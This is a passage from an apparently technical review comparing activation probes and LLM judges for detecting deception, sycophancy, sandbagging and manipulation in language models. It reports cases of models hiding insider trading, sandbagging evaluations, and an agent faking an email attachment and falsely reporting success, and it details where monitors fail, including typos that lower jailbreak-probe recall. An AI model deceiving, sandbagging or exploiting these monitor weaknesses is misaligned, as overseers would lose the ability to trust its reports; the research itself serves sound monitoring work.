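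One probe may not cover every kind of sycophancy. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for agreement on facts and on opinions each had an AUROC above 0.90 on their own kind. Testing each probe on the other kind lowered AUROC by 0.06 to 0.07 on a Gemma model and by 0.22 to 0.30 on a Llama model. Training on both kinds avoided the loss.

### The missing comparison on manipulation

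Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of probes and judges on labelled harmful manipulation, such as Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested judges on dark patterns, but did not test probes.

A fair test would use replies from the model that the probe monitors, with several people labelling each cue. The probe, the judge and a trained text classifier would all get the same conversations, and the probe and the classifier would train on the same labels. The test set should also include pairs that are hard to tell apart from the text alone, such as a real deadline and an invented one. Google DeepMind is well placed to run this experiment because it has thousands of policy conversations with Gemini 3 Pro and has already built probes for Gemini models.

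## Results on deception tasks

Scores on deception tasks are hard to compare because each depends on how the researchers got a model to deceive, who labelled the responses, and how much of the conversation a text-based detector could read. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the results of direct comparisons between probes and black-box monitors as mixed.

### Apollo Research's probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using true statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They tested it on cases of concealed insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play, which look quite different from the training data.

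*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reconstructs the insider-trading scenario, in which the model plays Alpha, an automated trading system at a firm called WhiteStone. Alpha receives a non-public tip that management wouldn't approve trading on, and compliance staff review its reports. Alpha deceives the firm if it trades on the tip and hides this. A judge has strong evidence of the deception if it reads the whole transcript, which contains both the tip and the misleading report, but very little if it reads only the report.

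Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't find the right one or withheld it, so a text judge needs to see the model's instructions or reasoning to tell the two cases apart.

The role-play test has 371 scenarios, each giving the model a character with a reason to lie. A user asks a question that bears on that reason, and the dataset pairs an honest reply with a deceptive one. The lie is in the reply's text, so a judge that also reads the scenario probably has most of the evidence it needs. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that AI generated most of this dataset and list the Apollo study among those that report no manual check of their LLM-based evaluation.

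Bajwa and Poesio report that Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on role-play. In a replication with the same model, layer and training data, Casademunt and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7% at a 1% false-positive rate, which they say matches Apollo's results.

Casademunt and colleagues set the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and replies. The false-positive rate on honest replies in the role-play scenarios could be much higher.

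Their probe for a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had an AUROC of only 0.817 on role-play but a recall of 90.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. The two figures must come from different sets of honest replies. If the threshold caught 90.1% of the lies and flagged only 1% of the honest role-play replies, the probe would score the lie higher in at least 0.901 × 0.99, or 89%, of the pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC would be at least 0.89. An AUROC of 0.817 means that the threshold must flag at least 9% of the honest role-play replies, not 1%. For the Llama probe, the same arithmetic allows any rate from 0% to 28%.

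An operator monitoring ordinary traffic may reasonably set the threshold on that traffic. But a customer-service chatbot that sells things is often in situations where it has a reason to lie, and this probe is most likely to flag honest replies by mistake in those situations.

### The same recipe on other models

Probes built with Apollo's recipe did much worse on other models. Bajwa and Poesio tried five kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.706 on role-play. Casademunt and colleagues got 0.791 on Qwen3-32B, with a recall of 59.1%. Their figures for the Qwen models are probably slightly too high, because they used the evaluation datasets to choose the layer and the wording of the training instructions.

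Bajwa and Poesio think model size explains the gap with Apollo's result. Size may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the 32-billion-parameter one.

Bajwa and Poesio also tested five probes on a second dataset, AI Liar, which contains 27 scenarios, each in an honest and a deceptive version. Four of the probes had an AUROC above 0.95, and the best reached 0.992. The user's question and the model's answer are identical in both versions, and only the facts in the system prompt change, so a text judge that couldn't see the system prompt would have an AUROC of 0.5.

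Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the probes did well on AI Liar because, as in the probes' training data, the context changes while the reply stays the same. In role-play, the reply changes while the context stays the same. The probes seem to have learned to recognise a context that calls for deception better than a deceptive reply. The tests by von Klinski and colleagues, in which some probes performed far worse once both answers shared a prompt, support this interpretation. A company that wants to catch its chatbot inventing deadlines faces the same difficulty as in role-play, because the chatbot's instructions are the same whether or not it lies.

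### False alarms on honest text

Apollo warned that its probe may partly respond to text about deception. Gupta and colleagues took two of Apollo's probes, one trained on the contrasting instructions and one on role-play data, and tested them on cases where the model says something false without trying to mislead anyone.

The probes often had high false-positive rates on three kinds of test prompt. Some prompts asked for sarcasm or "wrong answers only", some gave the model a character with limited knowledge, such as a medieval peasant, and some asked it to recite, translate or paraphrase a deceptive line. The researchers conclude that the probes are sensitive to surface cues and framing rather than intent.

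Whether all of these alarms are mistakes depends on the probe's purpose. A detector of false statements could reasonably flag a medieval peasant's claim that the sun goes round the earth, but for a detector of manipulation, this is clearly a false alarm. The translation cases are the most worrying in practice. If a customer pastes a suspicious text message into the phone company's chat and asks what it means, a probe like this could flag the chatbot for translating it.

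### Lies that nobody requested

Most of these tests use lies that researchers requested or wrote themselves. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separates such lies from spontaneous ones, which a model produces without being told to deceive. The researchers tested a probe on responses from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 on prompted deception but 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception, and the low end of that range is close to guessing.

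An overall score can hide poor performance on spontaneous lies, which made up only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses from the smaller model, or about 9%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on the prompted lies and 0.54 on the spontaneous ones, measured against the same honest responses, would have an AUROC of 0.94 on the whole set, the weighted average of the two.

This result is consistent with the drop that Cooney and colleagues found when they moved from models prompted to lie to models trained to lie. The drop may occur because the detectors respond to the instruction to lie, or because some of the false responses counted as spontaneous deception are errors that the model didn't recognise. A chatbot that invents a deadline because this tends to close sales is deceiving spontaneously, so the lower range is more relevant to detecting manipulation.

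Results on sandbagging are similarly uneven. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports an exercise in which auditors tried to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. Deception probes were arguably their most successful method in one phase. Across many evaluations, the probes gave clearly higher scores to a sandbagging model called Cedar than to a harmless reference model. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, since the probes tended to score Cedar's correct moves as more deceptive than its deliberate blunders.

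On another model, Oak, the probe scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when a password stopped it from doing so. The auditors also saw the probes respond to behaviour unrelated to sandbagging and had no straightforward way to correct for it. They didn't trust the probes enough to base their predictions on them, even though the probes were right about Cedar.

### Arguments for wrong answers

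*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with LLM judges on deceptive arguments, which are closer to persuasion than short lies are. It uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, in subjects such as nutrition, marketing and business ethics. A language model wrote an argument for either a correct or an incorrect answer, and the argument counted as deceptive if the answer was incorrect.

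The researchers first had a model rate how easy it would be to persuade an expert of each option, and filtered out unsuitable questions. An evaluator model then checked whether each argument supported its assigned answer, because small models often failed to follow the instruction. Of the smallest Qwen model's responses, 66.5% counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest.

The six models tested had 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Four were ordinary Qwen models, and two were trained by DeepSeek for reasoning. The probe was a logistic regression on the last token of the argument, which worked better than averaging over tokens.

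Probes on the models with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. Accuracy was 70% to 80% on the ordinary models with 7 billion or more parameters, and above 90% on the larger DeepSeek model. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers and peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The text baselines were two LLM judges, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Each read the question and the argument, then gave a label, a score and an explanation. GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, though the gap was smaller on arguments from the reasoning models. Boxo and colleagues describe the probes as competitive with the judges, particularly on larger models.

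This comparison tests whether the judge can identify the right answer as much as whether it can detect deception. A judge that can identify the right answer can label the argument without analyzing how it persuades. That may explain much of the difference between the two judges. The probe reads the activations of a model just instructed to argue for a particular answer. If that instruction was still in the context, the probe had access to evidence that the judges did not.

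Boxo and colleagues accept that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception, and that their explicit prompts heavily influence the results. The experiment shows that probes can distinguish arguments for wrong answers from arguments for right ones, but not that they can detect a misleading argument for a right answer, such as one that uses guilt to persuade someone to eat vegetables.

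### How many deception directions?

Boxo and colleagues also asked whether deception corresponds to a single direction in a model's activations. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection. It starts with an ordinary linear probe, whose weights define a direction u, scaled to length 1. The next step removes that direction from every activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

The new vectors contain no information that the first probe could use. The researchers then train a second probe on them, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than chance. They count one direction per round, and the total ranged from about 20 in the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to nearly 100 in the larger DeepSeek and Qwen models.

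The number of directions that successive probes find depends on the amount of training data as well as on the model, so a count of a hundred doesn't mean that the model has a hundred kinds of deception. A probe trained on a limited number of arguments only estimates the best direction, and removing its estimate leaves some of the signal behind. If the estimate is 60 degrees from the true direction, the part that remains has 87% of the original length, and the next probe can find it again.

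The result suggests that the evidence is spread widely through the activations. If so, a single linear probe probably misses much of it, which is one argument for training several probes or a larger one.

### Probes and judges on censored answers

Few studies report the accuracy of both a probe and a judge on the same deceptive responses. Casademunt and colleagues do so for the politically censored Qwen3 models introduced earlier. The table shows balanced accuracy.

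| Detector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored judge | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The censored model, judging its own answers as if another model had written them | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The probe on Qwen3-32B caught 85.7% of the false answers, close to the 89.8% caught by the GPT-4.1 mini judge. But it also flagged 43.0% of the truthful answers, compared with 6.1% for the judge. On the smaller model, the probe flagged only 3.2% of the truthful answers but missed almost a third of the false ones.

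GPT-4.1 mini had an advantage because the facts used to label the responses came from its own answers. Gemini 3 Flash checked those facts and labelled the responses. The censored models had no such advantage, but at least one of them still clearly beat the probe. When the truth is public knowledge, a judge is the better detector in these results, and the probe's main attraction is its lower cost.

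### Agents that misreport their work

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, make false reports. It contains 477 tasks set in simulated versions of everyday applications such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. Each task puts the agent under some pressure, such as a notice from an authority, a corrupted file or a limit on how many searches it can make, but an honest response is always possible.

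In one task, the user asks the agent to return a cabinet and forward the email containing the return label to a friend, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the same name as the original label, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task.

Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled the transcripts. It read what the agent wrote, what the tools returned, and a run of the same task without the pressure. In the first stage it extracted quotations, and in the second it decided from those quotations whether the agent's report was misleading. The researchers ran this procedure three times per transcript and required at least two matching verdicts. The labels distinguish three kinds of deception:

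- **Falsification** is an explicit claim that the record contradicts.
- **Concealment** is leaving out an important fact that the agent already knew.
- **Equivocation** is vague or evasive wording about a problem that the agent had already seen.

The labels "concealment", "equivocation" and "falsification" describe misleading content in the agent's report, not the agent's intent. For concealment and equivocation, the judge must show that the agent had seen the problem before it wrote the report. Falsification requires only a false claim and contradictory evidence, so an agent that announces success too early could count as deceptive without having lied.

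For the probe, the researchers ran transcripts from Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, and read the activations at one layer. Because GLM is a proxy model, this tests whether a probe can detect deception by processing a transcript with little compute, rather than by reading the activations of the model that deceived. Most of the evidence is in the transcript, which includes the tool results that contradict the false report.

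The probe scored each transcript by its highest token score. On falsification, with 37 positive and 295 negative transcripts, it had an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall depended heavily on the threshold.

| False positives per neutral turn | Falsification caught | Any of the three kinds caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 17.9% (7 of 39) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 35.9% (14 of 39) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 74.4% (29 of 39) |

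These figures are rough because there are so few positive cases. The 95% confidence interval around 21 of 37 runs from about 41% to 71%. The test also provides almost no evidence about concealment and equivocation, which are closer to the phone chatbot's misleading omissions, because only two of the 39 deceptive transcripts contained no falsification.

Zhang and colleagues call the probe experiment preliminary and don't report a text baseline for it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the judge, also wrote some of the training dialogues because real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce. The probe may therefore have learned to detect what Gemini labels as deception, and its score measures agreement with Gemini rather than with people.

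### What these error rates mean in use

About 11% of the transcripts in the falsification test were positive, a far higher share than would be found in most services. Even when the models were deliberately pressured, the judge found deception in only 1.7% of the GPT-6 Astra transcripts on which it reached a clear verdict, and in none of those from Claude Opus 5.

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations of ten turns each, and a more realistic 1 in 1,000 contains a falsification. That gives 100 deceptive conversations and 99,900 honest ones. The calculation assumes that the probe's measured recall holds for these shorter conversations, that its false-positive rate on neutral turns applies to this service, and that false alarms on different turns are independent.

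At the 2% setting, the probe catches about 57 of the 100 deceptive conversations. An honest conversation escapes a false alarm only if all ten turns do, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The probe therefore flags the other 18%:

99,900 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 18,300

| False positives per neutral turn | Deceptive conversations flagged | Honest conversations flagged | Flags that are correct |
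|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 9,600 | About 1 in 500 |
| 2% | 57 | 18,300 | About 1 in 320 |
| 5% | 100 | 40,100 | About 1 in 400 |

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. Moving from 2% to 1% halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the true ones.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that false alarms at different turns of a conversation are independent. An unusual conversation may set off the probe at several turns, so the same number of false alarms would fall on fewer conversations. If they all fell on the same 2% of conversations, the probe would flag about 2,000 honest ones.

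The AUROC in *AgentDecept* suggests that there is some clustering. At the 2% setting, the probe misses 43.2% of the positive transcripts. Every pair of a missed positive and a flagged negative is in the wrong order, and an AUROC of 0.979 allows only 2.1% of all pairs to be in the wrong order. The probe can therefore flag at most 0.021/0.432, or about 5%, of the negative transcripts. If turns were independent, it would flag about 28% of transcripts with 16 turns, the average length in the benchmark. (The neutral turns might also come from conversations that are harder for the probe than the 295 negatives.)

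A 5% rate would mean about 4,900 false flags in the hypothetical service, and a little over 1% of all flags would be correct. Even on this more favourable estimate, an operator couldn't treat a flag as proof of deception or block a reply because of it. The operator could still use the probe as a first filter to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

### The results side by side

The last column of the table shows which numbers are comparable. All of the tests concern false or misleading claims, and none measures manipulation through guilt, fear or social pressure.

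| Task | Detector | Text baseline | Result | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play lies | Linear probe, Llama 3.3 70B | None in the replication | AUROC 0.963; recall 86.7% at 1% false positives | AUROC comparable across the role-play rows. The 1% refers to ordinary requests |
| Role-play lies | Linear probe, Qwen3-32B | None | AUROC 0.791; recall 59.1% at 1% false positives | As above |
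| Role-play lies | Linear probe, Llama 3.1 8B | None | AUROC 0.706 | As above |
| Prompted and spontaneous lies | Probe, two Llama models | None | AUROC 0.90–1.00 prompted, 0.53–0.72 spontaneous | Only with each other |
| Arguments for wrong exam answers | Linear probe, models with at least 7 billion parameters | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy 70–80%, above 90% on a reasoning model | Not with the AUROC figures |
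| Censored political answers | Linear probe, two Qwen3 models | GPT-4.1 mini | Balanced accuracy 71.3% and 82.7%, against 91.8% and 96.3% for the judge | Probe and judge directly comparable, though the labels favour the judge |
| False reports by agents | Linear probe on a proxy model | None | AUROC 0.979; recall 56.8% at 2% false positives | Recall not comparable with role-play, because the 2% is per turn |

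## How each detector copes with unseen tactics

A model can manipulate people in ways that nobody labelled when building the detector. A probe or text classifier trained on guilt trips may have to score false urgency, and a judge may have to rate a tactic that its prompt doesn't mention. One way to test this is to leave one tactic out of a detector's training and measure how much worse the detector does on it.

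### Holding out one tactic

The table outlines a design for this test on the phone company's chatbot and contains no results. "Selective truth" means true statements chosen to mislead, such as the chatbot's line about extra data charges.

| Training tactics | Guilt | Fear | False urgency | Selective truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except guilt | **Unseen** | Seen | Seen | Seen |
| All except fear | Seen | **Unseen** | Seen | Seen |
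| All except false urgency | Seen | Seen | **Unseen** | Seen |
| All except selective truth | Seen | Seen | Seen | **Unseen** |
| All four | Seen | Seen | Seen | Seen |

The drop for guilt is the difference between the bottom and top scores in the guilt column. If a probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on guilt trips after training on all four tactics and 0.75 after training on the other three, the drop would be 0.20. Every row needs the same number of training examples, or part of the drop will come from having less data.

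The honest replies in the test matter as much as the manipulative ones. The fear column should include accurate warnings, and the false-urgency column should include real deadlines. Otherwise a detector trained on guilt could score well on fear by reacting to any emotional language, which would look like successful transfer.

An LLM judge has no training set to remove a tactic from, so the researcher would instead delete the tactic's definition and examples from the prompt, leave a general definition of manipulation, and compare the results with those from the full prompt.

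None of the studies described so far ran this test on manipulative cues. The nearest evidence comes from tests of lie-detection probes in which researchers changed the kind of lie, the writing style or the dataset.

### Why a probe may not transfer

A probe may have learned a feature that only accompanied the behaviour in its training data, such as a topic, a style or an instruction to deceive, so it fails when that feature is missing. The model may also represent different forms of deception along different directions in its activations, in which case a probe trained on one form would detect little of another.

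A simplified calculation shows how direction affects the score. Suppose manipulative replies differ from honest ones, on average, by a vector d of length 2. The probe's weights w have length 1, and its logits vary with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The average gap between the groups' logits is then

w·d = 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and d. If the probe points exactly along the guilt direction, the gap for guilt is 2, and with normally distributed logits the AUROC is 0.92. If fear lies 60 degrees away, its AUROC is 0.76. At 90 degrees it is 0.5, and at 110 degrees it is 0.31, so the probe ranks honest replies as more manipulative.

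Both explanations predict poor scores on a new dataset, so a failed transfer doesn't show which one is right. Better training data could fix a probe that learned the topic, but separate directions would require several probes or a larger one.

### Transfer between kinds of lie

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained linear probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. One dataset contains answers to factual questions, given under instructions to answer honestly or falsely. The others contain role-play and answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. The table shows AUROC on the largest model.

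| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every probe was essentially perfect on its own kind of lie, but a probe did much better than guessing on another kind in only one case. Probes sometimes transferred better on a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, where the role-play probe scored 0.87 on instructed lies and 0.85 on contradicted beliefs.

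Kumar checked whether the choice of layer was to blame by retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the test data. This didn't help on average. (The averages in this check are hard to interpret, because the starting figure for the largest model is 0.60, whereas the six transfer scores in the table above average 0.42.)

Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception occupy different regions of the activations, increasingly so in larger models. But the datasets also differ in format, and the probe for instructed lies seems to have learned to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie. When told to answer falsely, the largest model still included the correct answer 38% of the time. The probe separated these failed lies from honest answers (AUROC 0.998) about as well as it did the successful ones (1.000).

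Kumar also rejects a single deception direction, because a probe limited to the direction along which the activations vary most had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. That result doesn't rule one out, since the full linear probe also uses a single direction, given by its weights, and scored at least 0.998. The failed transfers are better evidence against a universal direction.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) varied the type of lie in the training data. They sampled 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested their probes on four parts of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark of lies that open-weight models generated themselves. The table gives AUROC for a linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, after training with fabrications. The last column is a rough upper bound from a probe trained on half of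 each test set.

| The model's lie | Layer 20% of the way through | Layer 66% of the way through | Upper bound at 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinces the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives an answer it doesn't believe, in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

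The high upper bounds suggest that the activations contained evidence that the transferred probe missed. The comparison isn't exact, because the upper-bound probe used activations from a follow-up question, while the transferred probe averaged them over the reply.

The probe did best (AUROC 0.84) when the model was trying to convince the user of something, the case closest to persuasion, though the researchers had explicitly instructed the model to do this. When the model denied having hazardous knowledge, the probe usually ranked the lie as more honest than the truth (AUROC 0.13). Reversing the probe's scores would raise the second AUROC to 0.87 but lower the first to 0.16, so an operator would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect.

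Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of a direct fabrication is inverted when it falsely denies having hazardous knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that these denials resemble refusals, which a probe may associate with honest behaviour. The researchers also accept that the gap between their synthetic training data and the test prompts probably contributed.

No type of training lie was best on every test. At the deeper layer, training on fabrications worked best for detecting lies meant to convince the user, and training on omissions worked best in both harmful contexts. Training on a mixture of all three types was never best. The study used omissions in training but never in testing, so it doesn't show whether a probe trained on fabrications would detect selective truth.

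Sycophancy probes have a similar problem. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained and tested probes on every pairing of five sycophancy datasets. The datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between them. A probe that works on one set of flattering replies may therefore miss another set that people would also call sycophantic. The experiments used Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

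### Eight writing styles

A new writing style can make a probe worse at detecting the same kind of lie. Kumar told Gemma to answer honestly or falsely in one of eight styles, including those of a pirate, a five-year-old and an academic. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on plain answers had an average AUROC of 0.485 across the styles. A probe trained on plain answers and four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four.

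Most of the probe's improvement came with a change of layer rather than with more varied training data. Kumar used layer 27 in the first experiment and layer 34 in the second. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged an AUROC of 0.921 on the four held-out styles. Adding the other styles to the training data raised this average by 0.062, with the largest gain on sarcastic answers, from 0.793 to 0.932.

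Kumar had little basis for choosing a layer from plain answers, because every layer after the first 30% of the network had an AUROC above 0.996 on them. Even a layer that failed badly on other styles looked nearly perfect. Developers should therefore include some unfamiliar text in the data they use to select a layer.

The test also kept the same basic instruction in every style, either "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer", so the improved probe may have become better at recognising that instruction. Kumar considers this at least as likely as the probe having learned a general representation of deception, and proposes testing it on deception that no system prompt requested.

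### Typos and unfamiliar datasets

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) of the security company Zenity studied how typing errors affect probes that detect malicious user prompts, such as jailbreaks and scam messages. They didn't test probes that detect manipulation by a model, but those could also be vulnerable to typing errors.

The probe read Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the user's message. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 97.4% of malicious prompts. The researchers then made an average of 3.3 character edits to each message, such as mistyping the last word or replacing a question mark with a full stop. The share of malicious prompts caught fell to 85.4%, although AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925.

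A typo rotated the activation vector at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect shrank to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to a typo just before it, while a probe that reads many tokens can rely on the unaffected ones. The table shows how many percentage points of recall each probe lost.

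| Tokens the probe reads | A few errors, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average over the message, after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Weighted average over the message (attention probe) | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The attention and MultiMax probes held up best overall. A larger probe that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, so the loss came from reading only that token rather than from the probe's simplicity. A probe that reads the chatbot's reply should be less affected by the user's typos, because their effect can fade over more tokens.

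Unfamiliar data reduced the probes' performance much more than typos did. The researchers trained each type of probe on 28 of their 29 datasets and tested it on the remaining one. Even without added typos, average AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. On the seven datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts, the last-token probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. On one dataset of harmless conversations about using software tools, all five types of probe flagged more than 97% of examples at a threshold of 0.5.

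Training on messages with errors raised the last-token probe's recall on the edited messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. Adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message and reading the activations at its end worked better, raising recall to 98.7%. This method resembles the follow-up questions used in lie detection. On the unfamiliar datasets, the added passage raised recall only from 38.9% to 47.2% on messages without typos.

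### Separate probes for separate lies

If one probe doesn't transfer, a developer can build several. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including concealment, white lies and partial truths, and trained a probe on each pair. They compared these probes with the standard honest-or-deceptive probe on ten datasets.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.689 |
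| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 targeted probes for each dataset, chosen after testing | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the highest of 16 scores will partly reflect luck. To check this, the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. This means many of the differences were real.

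The largest gain was on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly. A probe trained on lying under pressure raised AUROC on one part of MASK from 0.374 to 0.697. A probe for concealment raised AUROC on sandbagging from 0.518 to 0.657. Neither score is high enough for reliable monitoring.

Natarajan and colleagues also generated a test set for each of the 16 types, which let them choose the matching probe in advance. The matching probe beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked among the top three on eight. If the 16 targeted probes were ranked at random, we would expect the matching one to be in the top three on three sets.

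Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85. Partial truth, concealment and overt lies formed another cluster, with an average correlation of 0.53. These correlations suggest that a model has fewer deception directions than there are named types of deception, but they don't show whether a probe for overt lies would catch partial truths.

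Targeting may also reduce false alarms. The standard probe flagged many harmless examples of fiction, though the researchers don't report a rate. It also flagged a truthful answer about software faults in the 737 MAX, given by a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, while a probe for overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

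Running several probes, however, increases false positives. If eight probes each flag 1% of honest replies, independently of one another, together they flag 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. Keeping the total near 1% would require a much stricter threshold for each probe, which would lower recall. A set of targeted probes also still covers only the tactics that the developer thought to include.

### Keeping the directions that transfer

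In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to find which parts of a probe's training data would carry over to new situations. They trained a probe on role-play in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on insider trading and sandbagging.

The researchers first ran principal component analysis on the role-play activations and kept the 100 directions along which those activations varied most. For each direction, a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest, then described the difference. It also rated how likely the difference was to apply elsewhere. The researchers trained a new probe using only the 19 directions that twice received the highest rating the model gave.

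The table compares this probe's AUROC with the original's. The last column shows the AUROC the researchers could achieve by using labelled examples from the new task to choose the directions, while still training the probe on role-play.

| Test | Original probe | Directions chosen by the language model | Directions chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
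| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column supports the view that the original probe learned the wrong features. The role-play data contained directions that worked on both tasks, but the probe gave them too little weight. The directions it weighted most heavily transferred about as poorly as the full probe. On sandbagging, though, the language model recovered only a quarter of the possible improvement. The experiment also used only one model and one training dataset.

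Mahadik and Skapars asked a model to answer as characters such as a spin doctor, a flatterer, a whistleblower and a critic, and found the main directions in its activations that separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones. Training a probe on only three of these directions improved most transfers between datasets, especially the weakest, but sometimes reduced accuracy on the dataset used for training. An operator would probably accept that loss if the probe had to handle unfamiliar conversations.

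### More variety or more examples

Varying the training data gives mixed results because variety doesn't always remove the shortcuts a detector can learn. In Kumar's experiment, each style appeared with both honest and false answers, so the probe couldn't use style to predict the label. Moustafa and colleagues mixed types of lie, which may have left fewer examples of each type. In the FIBS experiments, adding data helped more than adding families.

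The practical difficulty with a new tactic may be finding any examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes trained on as few as one positive example. Their tasks were detecting spam emails and detecting dishonest answers on MASK.

One experiment compared balanced training sets with sets that kept the same few positive examples but added 1,750 negative ones for spam and 340 for MASK. With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives had little effect on AUROC.

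The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positive set this way helped about as much as doubling it with real examples. Expanding it to 10 or 20 times its original size with generated messages made the probe worse, probably because the probe began to learn their style.

These results would help a developer who has found three examples of a new manipulative tactic and has thousands of ordinary conversations. They don't show that the resulting probe would transfer. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text-message spam, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered recall by 3.1 percentage points in the one-to-ten range. Spam is also an easier concept for a model than a subtle attempt to mislead someone.

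### Text classifiers and judges under the same test

A text classifier needs new labels to identify a new tactic by name, but a classifier that gives a single score for "manipulation" can still score text that uses the tactic. Appeals to guilt and fear often share emotional language, so a classifier trained on one could plausibly detect some cases of the other. Selective truth can consist entirely of neutral, accurate sentences, so a classifier trained on emotional appeals has much less to recognise.

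The experiments described here don't measure this drop, because Duszenko's word-frequency classifier and Kumar's word-count baseline were both tested on data similar to their training data. Kumar's baseline had an AUROC of about 0.48 to 0.56, far below the probes. It seems to have been given the answers without the system prompt, since the instruction to lie would have revealed the label. The comparison therefore doesn't show that activations contain more evidence of deception than a full transcript, or that probes would cope better with a new tactic.

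An LLM judge may catch a tactic its prompt doesn't name if the prompt includes a general definition of manipulation. If it doesn't catch the tactic, a developer can add a definition of it, but then needs to validate the new prompt, since changing one definition can affect how the judge applies the others.

A judge's accuracy can also vary by subject, as it did across the sycophancy datasets of Bohacek and colleagues. The Google DeepMind judge was validated only on public policy, so anyone who wanted to use it on investment advice would need to validate it again first.

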